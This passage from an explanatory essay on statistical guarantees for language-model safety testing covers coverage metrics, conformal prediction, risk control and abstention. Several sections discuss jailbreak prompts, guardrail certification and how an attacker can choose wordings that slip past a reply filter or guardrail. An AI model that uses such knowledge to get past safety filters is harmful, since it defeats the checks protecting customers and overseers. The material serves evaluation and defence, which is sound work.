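The separate bounds are looser, but they stay valid if the mix of languages changes. The overall failure probability is a weighted average of the groups' failure rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Even if every customer next month writes in the same language, the bound of 1.8 percent still holds, provided the kinds of messages written in that language haven't changed.

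Separate groups would also help in the earlier product recall example. The system failed on every message about the recall, so one test from a group for recalls would have revealed the problem. The shop would have had to think of recalls in advance, which supports Hamlet and Taylor's advice to build cells around expected failures.

**Known mixes.** If the shop knows how common each group will be, it can calculate a weighted total. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the weights can matter. GPT-4o answered 90.9 percent of questions correctly on a yes-or-no reading test but only 55.2 percent on a multiple-choice one. Its overall accuracy therefore falls from about 87 percent to about 59 percent if the share of multiple-choice questions rises from 10 to 90 percent. For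 Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers accuracy only from 89 to 85 percent. Both tests have short lists of possible answers, so the mix can matter even when the model isn't producing free text.

To estimate the weights from a log of past messages, the shop must be able to tell each message's group from the message alone. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) discuss this difficulty in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a study of models that read the official hazard statements for chemicals. They divided the chemicals into those with one statement and those with several. But the number of statements is part of the answer, so a log of requests wouldn't show which group each request belonged to. They suggest grouping by something visible in the input instead, such as the size of the molecule. The shop can sort messages by language, but it can't use a group such as "messages that lead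 to a forbidden promise" until it has seen the replies.

**Groups with few tests.** Both of these studies use a statistical model in which results from one group affect the estimates for related groups. In Tunctürk and colleagues' experiment, none of the three models tested failed in 18 to 20 runs each on chemicals with one hazard statement. The upper estimates of their failure rates on these chemicals were still 7.6, 11.5 and 13.7 percent, and were higher for models that failed more often on the other chemicals. Using results from other groups in this way is sensible if the groups are alike. For a rare hazard that may be unlike the others, tests from that group alone are safer evidence.

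Repeating the same input adds little information about the other inputs in its group. Tunctürk and colleagues tested only nine chemicals, about ten times each. When they counted results by chemical rather than by run, the upper estimate of GPT-5-mini's overall failure rate rose from 3.6 to 33.5 percent, even though the model never failed.

**Hazard types.** Dividing a safety benchmark by type of hazard can reveal a weakness that an average hides, but it leaves few tests for each type. Suppose AdvBench's 520 harmful requests were sorted into 13 equal groups, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. If each request were a random draw from its group, a model that passed them all would have an upper bound on its failure rate of 7.2 percent for any one hazard, against 0.57 percent overall. For all 13 bounds to hold together, each would have to rise to 13 percent. Each group would also need its own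 human-labelled replies to measure the judge's accuracy, which varies with the type of harm.

A total weighted by ordinary use can be misleading for hazards, because an attacker chooses which kind of request to make. The rate for the worst hazard is more informative, but it is still an average over the requests in that group, and an attacker can pick the wording that works best. The attacker may also pick a hazard that isn't on the list.

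## Do coverage metrics show that a test suite is sufficient?

Coverage metrics measure the share of a model's internal parts that the test inputs activate. This share is the suite's test coverage, which is different from answer coverage. The list of what to cover comes from the model itself instead of from someone's idea of the hazards.

Coverage metrics come from ordinary software testing, where programmers count the lines of code that their tests execute. A test can't reveal a fault in a line that never runs, so covering more lines makes tests more likely to find faults, as *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) explains. But *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), a study of software tests written by language models, points out that a test can cover a program's branches without checking that the program does what it should.

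Counting the lines of code that tests run is of little use for a neural network, because almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced a count of neurons, the units inside a network that each compute one number, called an activation.

### Neuron coverage in a tiny network

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its activation above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = neurons above t on at least one test / all neurons.

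Suppose a very simple router counts the payment words (a) and parcel words (b) in a message and has three neurons:

- Neuron 1 = max(0, a − b)
- Neuron 2 = max(0, b − a)
- Neuron 3 = max(0, a + b − 2)

The billing score is the value of neuron 1, and the returns score is the value of neuron 2 plus half the value of neuron 3. The router picks whichever scores higher. The shop runs three tests, and the router passes all of them.

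| Test message | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Queue | Coverage so far, t = 0.5 | Coverage so far, t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 payment word | 1, 0, 0 | Billing | 33 percent | 0 percent |
| 1 parcel word | 0, 1, 0 | Returns | 67 percent | 0 percent |
| 3 payment words, 1 parcel word | 2, 0, 2 | Billing | 100 percent | 67 percent |

The same three tests cover everything at one threshold and two thirds at the other, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold.

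Suppose a customer complains about being charged twice for a parcel, in a message containing two payment words and two parcel words. Only neuron 3 activates, and the router wrongly sends the message to returns. The suite missed this failure despite full coverage at t = 0.5. Adding the message to the suite wouldn't raise coverage at either threshold, because an earlier test already activated neuron 3.

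The metric also does not depend on the router's answers. If a programmer accidentally swapped the two queue names, every test would fail, but coverage would still be 100 percent. The formal definition in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) includes only neurons in the layers between the input and the output.

### What happened with image classifiers

*DeepXplore* searched for images on which several networks disagreed, while also trying to activate more neurons. The 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three classifiers, which suggested that ordinary test sets leave much of a network unexplored. Other researchers soon proposed finer metrics, some of which divide each neuron's range into sections and count the sections that tests reach. Others count the neurons whose values go outside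 the range seen in training.

Critics questioned whether these searches found failures because they raised coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that images altered to fool a classifier occur throughout the space that coverage metrics divide. A program that looks for those images will find failures whether or not it raises coverage.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption that networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods, and retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which gave 100 models including the originals. They found only a limited correlation between robustness and the eight coverage metrics they studied, and concluded that raising coverage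 doesn't help improve robustness.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues added a reward for coverage to a standard attack. The attack then found fewer failures, and its inputs looked less natural. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained models on tests that a coverage-guided program had generated. According to the summary in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the models' quality didn't rise with coverage, and the program was less effective than an ordinary attack. The models in these studies were all classifiers with short lists of labels, so free-text output can't explain the weak link between coverage and failures.

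### Language models

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage metrics on transformer language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Counting the same metric with different thresholds separately, they had 11 versions. They tested each version on three kinds of model, so most of their results are out of 33.

One experiment tested whether coverage responds to failures or just to new text. The researchers started with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added 5,000 slightly altered ones. In one version, the alterations were harmless noise that left the model's answer unchanged, and in the other they made the model answer wrongly. According to the abstract, the failing inputs raised coverage by only 0.32 percent more than the noisy ones. The paper gives 0.28 percent elsewhere, and the increases in its table average about 4.6 percentage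 points for noise and 4.8 for failures. On any of these figures, nearly all of the increase came from adding new text. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 comparisons, so failures do affect what happens inside the model, but the effect on coverage is too small to show whether a suite contains many of them.

One metric, which measures how the neurons in a layer vary together, fell when the researchers added failing inputs. A modified version depended on the order of the tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) had already published a critical review of this metric in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*.

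Coverage was much better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared suites of varied texts with suites made mostly of near-copies, and the metrics ranked them correctly in 26 of 33 classification cases. In 30 of 33, the metrics also correctly ranked suites by how balanced their categories were. When the models wrote translations and summaries instead of assigning labels, the metrics ranked suites by diversity correctly in 18 of 22 cases, so the move to free text made little difference.

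The researchers also used coverage to guide a search for failures. Random changes to 1,000 starting texts produced 1,589 failures in 10,000 attempts. Keeping the changed texts that raised basic neuron coverage and altering them further produced 1,604, a difference that chance could easily explain. Using three metrics together produced 2,045, a failure rate 4.56 percentage points (29 percent) higher than with random changes. The abstract reports this gain correctly, but the introduction gives 3.35 percent, which matches none of the published results. Random changes are a weak form of attack, so beating them doesn't show that coverage is the best guide.

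### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar text

An earlier study, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), had seemed more encouraging about safety. It applied five metrics to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. When 500 jailbreaks were added to 1,500 ordinary questions, neuron coverage in the attention layers of four models rose by an average of 15.23 percent, compared with 3.16 percent when the additions were paraphrases of existing questions. In the other main type of layer, jailbreaks raised coverage by only 2.96 percent.

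Two of the four models had no safety training to bypass, but jailbreaks still raised coverage in their attention layers by 8 and 24 percent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the jailbreaks' unusual templates may be part of the reason. If so, coverage rose because the text was unfamiliar, as it did in Ren and colleagues' experiment, and not because the text was dangerous.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, tried to solve this problem by replacing neurons with directions in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. Their method has three steps:

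1. Run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record its hidden states in the middle layers. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the 64 directions along which these states differ most.
2. Run each test prompt through the model and measure how far its hidden state lies along each direction. For direction v, this is v · (h − m), where h is the prompt's hidden state and m is the average for the 100 harmful prompts.
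3. Calculate six coverage figures. The simplest is the share of directions on which at least one test scores above 5. Another is the share of pairs of directions that a single test activates together. The rest concern the strongest directions, the range of scores, and clusters of similar prompts.

Wei and colleagues designed the metrics around three principles. Rewording a prompt already in the suite should add little coverage, as should adding harmless prompts, while successful jailbreaks should add a lot. They tested this on three models of about 7 billion parameters, with harmful prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench and ORBench. The table shows the average increase in coverage from adding the same number of prompts of each kind.

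| Prompts added | Five neuron-level metrics, SorryBench / ORBench | RACC, SorryBench / ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 8.8 / 7.9 percent | 5.8 / 11.0 percent |
| Rewordings | 7.8 / 21.7 percent | 1.7 / 6.7 percent |
| Harmless prompts | 21.6 / 43.3 percent | 0.8 / 2.7 percent |
| Successful jailbreaks | 9.6 / 12.9 percent | 7.7 / 17.9 percent |

When Wei and colleagues added ordinary requests to a suite of harmful ones, these harmless prompts raised the neuron-level metrics more than anything else did. Zhou and colleagues had added jailbreaks to a suite of ordinary questions. In both cases, the prompts least like the rest of the suite raised coverage sharply. RACC largely ignores harmless prompts, which is an improvement over the neuron-level metrics.

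The evidence that RACC rewards successful jailbreaks is weaker. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised RACC by 7.7 percent, but the same number of other harmful prompts raised it by 5.8 percent. Wei and colleagues say that jailbreaks beat other harmful prompts at every setting for the three coverage metrics that treat directions separately. But in their table for the model Vicuna on SorryBench, jailbreaks added less coverage than other harmful prompts at every setting except one, where neither added any.

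The method may explain this. All 100 prompts in the first step are harmful, so the directions represent differences among harmful prompts, mostly in topic, such as weapons or self-harm, and not the difference between prompts that work and prompts the model refuses. In one experiment, the prompt that increased pair coverage the most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 of the 64 directions, and so covered 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs.

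### From high coverage to safety

Ren and colleagues' data show that a test suite can reach full coverage and still miss failures. They tested BERT, a language model used here as a classifier. At an activation threshold of 0.25, the 5,000 original inputs activated 100 percent of BERT's neurons, and BERT classified all of them correctly. The researchers then made it fail on 5,000 slightly altered inputs.

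Neuron coverage and RACC both measure how inputs activate a model internally, not how many outputs it can produce or whether they are acceptable. Zhou and colleagues took their main measurements at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. If the shop restricted its reply generator to ten queue names, the same prompts would have the same coverage at that point. The larger output space therefore can't be the reason that coverage fails to show a model is safe, because coverage didn't show that for classifiers either.

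Low coverage doesn't imply danger either. The binomial bound from 2,995 clean random tests holds even if the tests activate only a third of the neurons. It would not hold if the shop had picked the messages to raise coverage.

### Finding gaps and ordering tests

Coverage is more useful for deciding what to test next. If no prompt in the shop's suite activates a direction associated with self-harm, the testers should add prompts that do. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, 100 prompts from ten categories of harm scored 52 percent higher on RACC than 100 prompts from two, while the neuron-level metrics barely changed.

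However, RACC can find gaps only for hazards that its calibration prompts include. When the researchers calibrated it on two categories of harm, coverage was 25 percent lower for prompts from other categories than for prompts from those two. They present this as evidence that the metric measures the intended concepts. It also means that a suite can score well without testing a hazard that the calibration prompts leave out.

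*Qwen-Scope* (2026) looks for redundancy in a similar way, using features learned from a model's activations. If many questions in a benchmark activate the same features, a smaller set of questions may rank models just as well. Two benchmarks that activate mostly the same features probably test the same abilities.

Testers can also use coverage to decide which tests to run first. Wei and colleagues mixed useful prompts with an equal number of rewordings and harmless requests, then ranked batches by how much coverage they added. On SorryBench, 70 percent of the prompts in the first half of RACC's ranking were useful, compared with 25 percent for the neuron-level metrics and the 50 percent expected from a random order. In another experiment, 70 percent of the prompts were jailbreaks that had failed. The first half of the batches contained an average of 110 successful attacks when ranked by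 RACC and 89 when ranked by the neuron-level metrics. Ranking this way saves work because measuring coverage requires the prompt and the model's hidden states but not a reply, so testers can rank thousands of prompts before anyone has to judge a reply. Wei and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

### What would turn coverage into a guarantee

A coverage figure would support a guarantee if passing tests on inputs that activate certain parts of a model ruled out failures on other inputs that activate the same parts. This is the problem of homogeneous cells again, except that the cells are defined by the model's internal parts instead of by its inputs.

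In the tiny router, the misrouted message activated neuron 3 alone, a combination that none of the three tests produced. Counting combinations would have exposed the gap, but the number of possible on-off combinations grows from 8 for three neurons to about 10^301 for 1,000. Ren and colleagues left out metrics based on paths and combinations of neurons because the computation they require grows exponentially.

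Even covering every combination of active neurons wouldn't make the test suite sufficient. A message with four payment words and three parcel words activates neurons 1 and 3, as the third test did, but it goes to returns instead of billing. Within each combination, the router's scores are linear functions of the word counts, so a verifier could prove exactly which messages go to which queue. That guarantee wouldn't depend on the coverage figure.

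An empirical guarantee is also conceivable. Researchers could plant known faults in many copies of a model, build test suites of equal size but different coverage, and count the faults each suite missed. Some metrics already use altered models. *ADEPT* (2026), a toolkit for measuring test-set adequacy, includes two that check whether a suite can distinguish altered copies from the original. If suites above a certain coverage reliably missed few faults, a developer could put an upper confidence bound on the share missed. The bound would hold only for models and faults like those in the experiment, and it could still fail to account for a hidden trigger that no test sets off.

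## Can a conformal guarantee hold without a finite list of answers?

Answer coverage, unlike test coverage, is about the next message. It is the probability that a set of candidate answers to that message contains an acceptable one. Conformal prediction lets the shop choose this probability in advance for any classifier, however inaccurate. The procedure works because the set can always grow to include every possible label, which isn't possible with written replies.

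### A set of queues for each message

Suppose the shop wants its router to return a set of queues that contains the correct one 90 percent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common method, split conformal prediction. The shop sets aside some messages that played no part in training the router and whose correct queues it knows. With 199 of these calibration messages, the steps are:

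1. Give each message a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the router assigns to the correct queue. A high score means the router was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where n is the number of messages, α is the accepted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 200 × 0.9 = 180, so the threshold is the 180th smallest score.
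3. For a new message, score every queue in the same way and return all those at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the router outputs every queue it gives a probability of at least 15 percent. For a message about a double charge on a returned kettle, it might give billing 55 percent, returns 30 percent and every other queue less than 5 percent. The set is then "billing or returns".

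The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration messages and the new one could be reordered without changing their joint probability. Under that assumption, the score of the new message's correct queue is equally likely to take any of the 200 places among all the scores, so it has a 180 in 200 chance of being at or below the threshold. Ties can only raise that chance. The router doesn't have to be accurate. One that assigned probabilities at random would also reach 90 percent, but it would have to return about nine of the ten queues.

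The shop can reach any coverage target because the set can grow to include all ten queues, one of which is correct. If the shop asked for 99.9 percent coverage, step 2 would require the 200th smallest of 199 scores, which doesn't exist, so the procedure would return all ten queues every time. Those sets would meet the guarantee but be useless. The shop would need at least 999 calibration messages to get an actual score as the threshold for that target.

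A conformal guarantee can hold even when the number of possible outputs is infinite. Angelopoulos and Bates also apply the method to models that predict a number, such as a delivery time. The prediction set is then an interval, say 3 to 8 days, which contains infinitely many values but can be written with two numbers. The interval can also widen as far as the guarantee requires.

### The ceiling on answer coverage

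Free-text replies form neither a short list nor an interval. The shop could score every possible reply and define the set as all those scoring below a threshold, but *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no practical way to list or describe such a set. Testers therefore sample a fixed number of replies to each question and choose the set from those. If none of the sampled replies is acceptable, no threshold can put an acceptable one in the set, so answer coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which sampling finds an acceptable answer.

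Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate this limit from calibration questions. They sample 20 replies to each question and give each reply a reliability score. The set contains the replies that score above a cutoff, and they choose the strictest cutoff for which

(calibration questions whose set has no acceptable answer + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

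The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the new question is also a miss. Suppose 60 of 199 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their 20 samples. Those 60 are misses even at the loosest cutoff, which keeps every sample, so the left-hand side can't fall below 61/200, or 30.5 percent. A shop that asked for a 10 percent error rate would get all 20 samples for every question, and answer coverage would be about 70 percent.

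Li and colleagues give the minimum as 60/200, or 30 percent, because their formula leaves out the extra 1. Under their theorem, the guarantee holds for any target at or above that figure, but for a target of 30.2 percent their rule gives no cutoff. The gap is 1/(n + 1), which is negligible with the 2,000 or so calibration questions they used for each dataset. Sampling error matters more. If 60 of 199 questions have no acceptable answer, a 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval for the true share runs from about 24 to 37 percent. So 30.5 percent is the lowest error rate the rule can certify from these questions, and the true limit may be higher or lower.

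They tested the method on six question-answering datasets, with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Coverage usually missed the target when the accepted error rate was below the calculated minimum, and met it otherwise. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, with diminishing returns. The minimum also depends on the judge, which here was a program that compared each reply with a reference answer. Requiring a closer match raised the minimum.

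Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, found the same ceiling with 50 sampled answers per question and a coverage target of 90 percent. Three models answered questions from six datasets. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, coverage equalled the share of questions with a matching answer among the samples. Only two of the 18 reached the target. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, both coverage and the share with a matching answer were 36.7 percent. Across all the questions, that share rose only from 61 percent for Qwen3-8B to 66 percent for Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger. Today's strongest models would probably do better on these questions, but the same limit would apply to questions they can't answer.

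Azizi also trained a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether sampling would find a matching answer. Average coverage was 74 percent on the questions it selected and 65 percent on all questions. The classifier picked out easier questions rather than raising coverage on the full set, and coverage on the easier questions still fell short of 90 percent. If a share ρ of the selected questions have no matching answer, coverage on the selected questions can't exceed 1 − ρ.

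### Estimating what the samples missed

Noorani and colleagues remove the ceiling by adding a label, "everything else", which stands for every answer that sampling didn't produce. A set that includes this label always counts as containing the right answer, much as a set of all ten queues does for the router. Such a set is of little use to a customer, so the method is designed to include the label only when sampling has probably missed a good answer.

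It judges this from the missing mass, the total probability of answers that haven't yet appeared. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

answers seen exactly once / number of samples.

Suppose the shop samples 20 replies to a question about a late parcel and groups those that mean the same thing. One answer appears nine times, another six times, a third twice, and three others once each. The estimated missing mass is 3/20, or 15 percent. This is reasonable because, if we hid one of the 20 replies at random, there would be a 3 in 20 chance of picking one of the three answers seen only once, and only those would be missing from the other 19 replies.

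Answers seen twice indicate how much another sample would help. Noorani and colleagues estimate that one more sample lowers the missing mass by

2 × (answers seen exactly twice) / (number of samples)².

In the example this is 2/400, or half a percentage point. The program stops sampling when the expected gain falls below a limit, which it sets to keep the average number of samples within a budget.

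A calibration step then determines when to include the extra label. An answer that appeared among the samples gets a score of 1 minus its estimated probability, and "everything else" gets 2 minus the estimated missing mass. If 139 of 199 calibration questions have the right answer among their samples, those 139 have scores of at most 1, and the other 60 have scores between 1 and 2. The 180th smallest score is then the 41st smallest of those 60. If that score is 1.7, the set for a new question contains every sampled answer, plus "everything else" when the estimated missing mass is at least 30 percent. The estimate for the parcel question is 15 percent, so its set leaves out the extra label. The method can now meet the 90 percent target, although the model is no better at finding answers than before.

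On 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, with a coverage target of 95 percent, 16.5 percent of the sets included "everything else". Since the sets met the target, about 78 percent of problems received a set that contained the right answer without including "everything else". Two earlier methods, adapted to use the same label, included it in 61 and 70 percent of their sets.

The Good–Turing estimate concerns answers the model might still give, which may not include the right one. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times has an estimated missing mass of zero. The coverage guarantee still holds because such cases also occur in the calibration data and push the threshold up, but more sets then have to include the extra label. Azizi tested whether the estimate could identify questions where no sampled answer matched the correct one. It scored 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and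 the rule based on it declined to answer 88 percent of questions. Azizi's own detector scored 0.78 and declined 46 percent.

### Bounding an average loss

A shop that sends a single reply needs a limit on how often that reply is bad, which answer coverage doesn't provide. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) provides one without requiring a list of answers. It replaces the question "is the right answer in the set?" with a loss, which can be any bounded measure of how bad an outcome is.

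The system needs a setting that makes it more cautious, and the loss must never rise as caution increases. For losses between 0 and 1, the tester chooses the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on the calibration cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The proof assigns the new case the worst possible loss. Exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average, which the rule keeps at or below α. If the loss is 1 when the set lacks the right label and 0 otherwise, this reduces to split conformal prediction.

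The theorem also requires that the most cautious setting have a loss of at most α on every case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states a version in which the loss falls to zero as caution increases. The router meets this condition by returning all ten queues. A set of sampled replies doesn't, because its loss stays at 1 when no sample is acceptable. But a generator that is allowed to refuse can meet it if refusing counts as zero loss.

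Suppose a filter gives each of the shop's replies a risk score. The shop sends replies that score below a cutoff and replaces the others with "A colleague will answer you soon." The loss is 1 if a forbidden refund promise reaches the customer. With 199 calibration replies and a target of 1 percent, the shop can choose the highest cutoff that lets through at most one forbidden promise. For a target of 0.1 percent, the shop needs at least 999 calibration replies, and with exactly 999 the cutoff must block every forbidden promise among them. The shop can set either cutoff without knowing what else the generator could have written.

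The binomial bound needed 2,995 clean tests for the same 0.1 percent because its guarantee is stronger. It holds with 95 percent confidence for the particular system tested, whereas the conformal figure is an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 replies, up to 5 percent of those samples would produce a cutoff that lets through forbidden promises in more than 0.3 percent of cases.

The guarantee depends on the condition that more caution never makes things worse. If the shop had the generator try again instead of sending the standard message, the second reply might contain a forbidden promise that the first did not. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when more caution can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

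Refusing every message also satisfies the bound, so a low failure rate means little without the share of messages answered. A system that answers 1 percent of messages and gets half of those wrong fails on only 0.5 percent of all messages. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, therefore studies the error rate among the answers a system actually gives. If its error rate without refusals is μ and the target is α, the system must refuse at least

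(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its inputs. This follows from the best case, in which every refusal removes an error. A model with 72 billion parameters that extracted names from text had an average error of 24 percent, so it would have to refuse at least 15.6 percent of inputs to get down to 10 percent. For a model with 3 billion parameters and an error of 42 percent, the minimum is 35.6 percent. The formula has no term for the number of possible outputs. On multiple-choice science questions, where Kotte's models were wrong 52 percent of the time on average, the minimum is 46 percent.

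*CARE* (2026) applies risk control to long texts, using a loss between 0 and 1 for each medical summary to limit hallucinations. The tester must still be able to calculate the loss, which for a summary or a customer reply is a judge's verdict. A recent refinement, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), also assumes a known loss and exchangeable cases.

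### A bound on a guardrail's score

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a guardrail model, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be safe, both to steer a generator and to certify it. The guardrail checks the reply at the end of each claim, which is usually a sentence. If the risk is too high, the program deletes the claim and has the generator write another. To certify a configuration, the researchers run it on calibration prompts and compute an upper bound on its risk from the average guardrail score, where

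risk = 1 − the guardrail's probability that the reply is safe.

Their theorem is worded as a guarantee that an individual reply's risk stays below the bound with high probability, but the inequalities in the proof bound only the average risk, which is a weaker result. Suppose the guardrail gives 95 percent of replies a risk of 0.02 and the rest a risk of 0.9. The average is 0.064, and with enough calibration prompts the bound would be only slightly higher. Yet 1 reply in 20 has a risk of 0.9, so a claim that 99 percent of replies stay below the bound would be false.

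Kang and colleagues tested the method on prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with text added to make the attacks stronger. The method had the lowest risk of the six they compared, and the risk stayed below a 10 percent limit in every certified configuration. It took about 7 seconds per prompt, compared with more than 40 seconds for writing ten replies and choosing the safest.

These results concern the guardrail's average score, for one configuration, on prompts like those used for calibration. The researchers acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality. Because the program rewrites text until it passes the guardrail, a low score is partly a product of the method. Failures the guardrail can't detect may become more common. If the shop rejected whole replies and sampled again, and the guardrail rejected 20 percent of them, a kind of failure it never detects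 would rise from 0.1 percent of replies to 0.125 percent.

### Declining to answer

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model write one reply and then decide whether to give it or say "I don't know". The method doesn't need a list of possible answers, because the decision depends on an uncertainty score for that one reply.

The procedure gives two guarantees, the first of which is about how often the model answers. If the shop has 199 calibration questions and wants the model to answer 70 percent of new ones, it sets the cutoff at the 140th smallest uncertainty score. The model will then answer between 70 and 70.5 percent of the time, by the same ranking argument as for the router.

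The other guarantee concerns how often those answers are correct, and it comes from Bayes' rule:

P(correct, given that it answers) ≥ (share of correct replies kept) × (overall accuracy) / (share of questions answered).

Suppose 120 of the 199 calibration replies are correct, and 105 of those 120 fall below the cutoff. After the usual conformal correction, the share of correct replies kept is at least 105/121, or 86.8 percent. The overall accuracy is 120/199, or 60.3 percent, and the share answered is at most 70.5 percent. Multiplying the first two percentages and dividing by the third gives a lower bound of about 74 percent on accuracy among the answered replies.

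This calculation treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy, which Xu and colleagues justify by exchangeability. But exchangeability only makes the two equal on average over many calibration sets. For this calibration set, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on accuracy is about 54 percent, which would reduce the result from 74 to about 67 percent. A shop that wanted a result with a known confidence level would have to account for this uncertainty.

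Across six datasets, the method's answers were correct 75 percent of the time on average. Xu and colleagues calculate their uncertainty score partly from changes in the model's internal activations. With Gemma-3-4B, the score separated right answers from wrong ones better than eight other scores on every dataset, although its lead on one was only 0.01. A better score makes the model's answers more accurate at the same answering rate.

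Both guarantees hold only for questions like the calibration questions. "Correct" means correct according to the judge, which here combined three language models. The method would also need far more accurate answers to be useful against rare failures. A forbidden promise that the generator makes very confidently has a low uncertainty score, so the model would give that reply.

### Averages and individual prompts

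All these guarantees are averages over prompts. Suppose 90 percent of the shop's messages are in English and 10 percent in French, and the router's sets contain the correct queue for 97 percent of English messages but only 27 percent of French ones. The overall coverage is

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.90,

so the router meets its target while failing most French customers.

Coverage of 90 percent for every individual message would be better, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that no method can guarantee exactly this without assumptions about how the data are distributed. When inputs vary continuously, any method that guaranteed it would have to return trivial sets, according to earlier work reviewed in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025). Such inputs never repeat, so the calibration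 data contain no case with exactly the same input, and the correct answer there could be an exception. Customer messages aren't continuous, but most are new, so the shop has almost the same problem. Because the problem comes from the inputs, it affects the router as much as the generator.

The shop can calibrate separately for each group. With 199 calibration messages in each language, it can guarantee 90 percent coverage for English and for French, but each guarantee is still an average over messages in that language. A bound on one prompt's elicitation probability avoids averaging over prompts, but it covers only that prompt.

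### When somebody chooses the next prompt

An attacker breaks exchangeability by choosing a prompt because the system handles it badly. Suppose the attacker finds a wording for which the router gives the correct queue a probability of 1 percent. That queue's score is 0.99, above the threshold of 0.85, so the set leaves it out. If the attacker sends the message 1,000 times, coverage on those messages is zero. The ranking argument no longer applies, because the attacker picked the message for its high score.

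The shop's reply filter fails in the same way if an attacker finds a wording that produces a forbidden promise with a low risk score. Neither failure depends on how many outputs the system has. The standard conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, so they don't cover an attacker who can send any prompt.

Adding attacks to the calibration data helps only if future attacks are like them. Kang and colleagues calibrated on prompts with adversarial text, but they optimised that text against the generator without the guardrail. An attacker who also searched for ways past the guardrail would send a different kind of prompt, which the certificate wouldn't cover.

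Angelopoulos and colleagues extend risk control to adversarial losses. The tester defines the loss on each calibration prompt as the worst result over a fixed set of changes to that prompt. If the original prompts are exchangeable, the guarantee then covers an attacker who can make only those changes. The method needs a reliable search for the worst change to every calibration prompt and a natural limit on what an attacker may change, and both are usually missing for language models.

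Exchangeability can also fail without an attacker. Kotte set refusal thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate without refusals was above the target. The error rate with refusals exceeded the target in 14 cases. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed result failed in the same number of cases at all seven adjustment speeds. It worked well when the data changed gradually, reducing violations from 60 percent to 4 percent in one test of change over time.

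Kotte also tried a monitor that receives the correct result for every case, including those the model declined to answer. It correctly certified none of the 16 transfers, and it still let the model answer 65 to 97 percent of the time on data where the target was achievable. To use such a monitor, the shop would have to pay somebody to mark the replies its filter blocked as well as the ones it sent.

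## What happens to the guarantees when outputs become actions?

An agent's actions change its later inputs, so it can move outside the conditions it was tested under even without an attacker. A tester who wrote 2,995 separate situations and checked one action in each may not have included any that follow a mistaken refund.

Small failure rates also add up over a long run. Suppose the agent breaks a rule with probability 0.1 percent at every step and takes 200 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

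1 − 0.999^200 = 18.1 percent.

The steps of a run are rarely independent, but the union bound, the argument behind the Bonferroni correction, holds anyway. It limits the chance of at least one failure to 200 × 0.1 percent = 20 percent.

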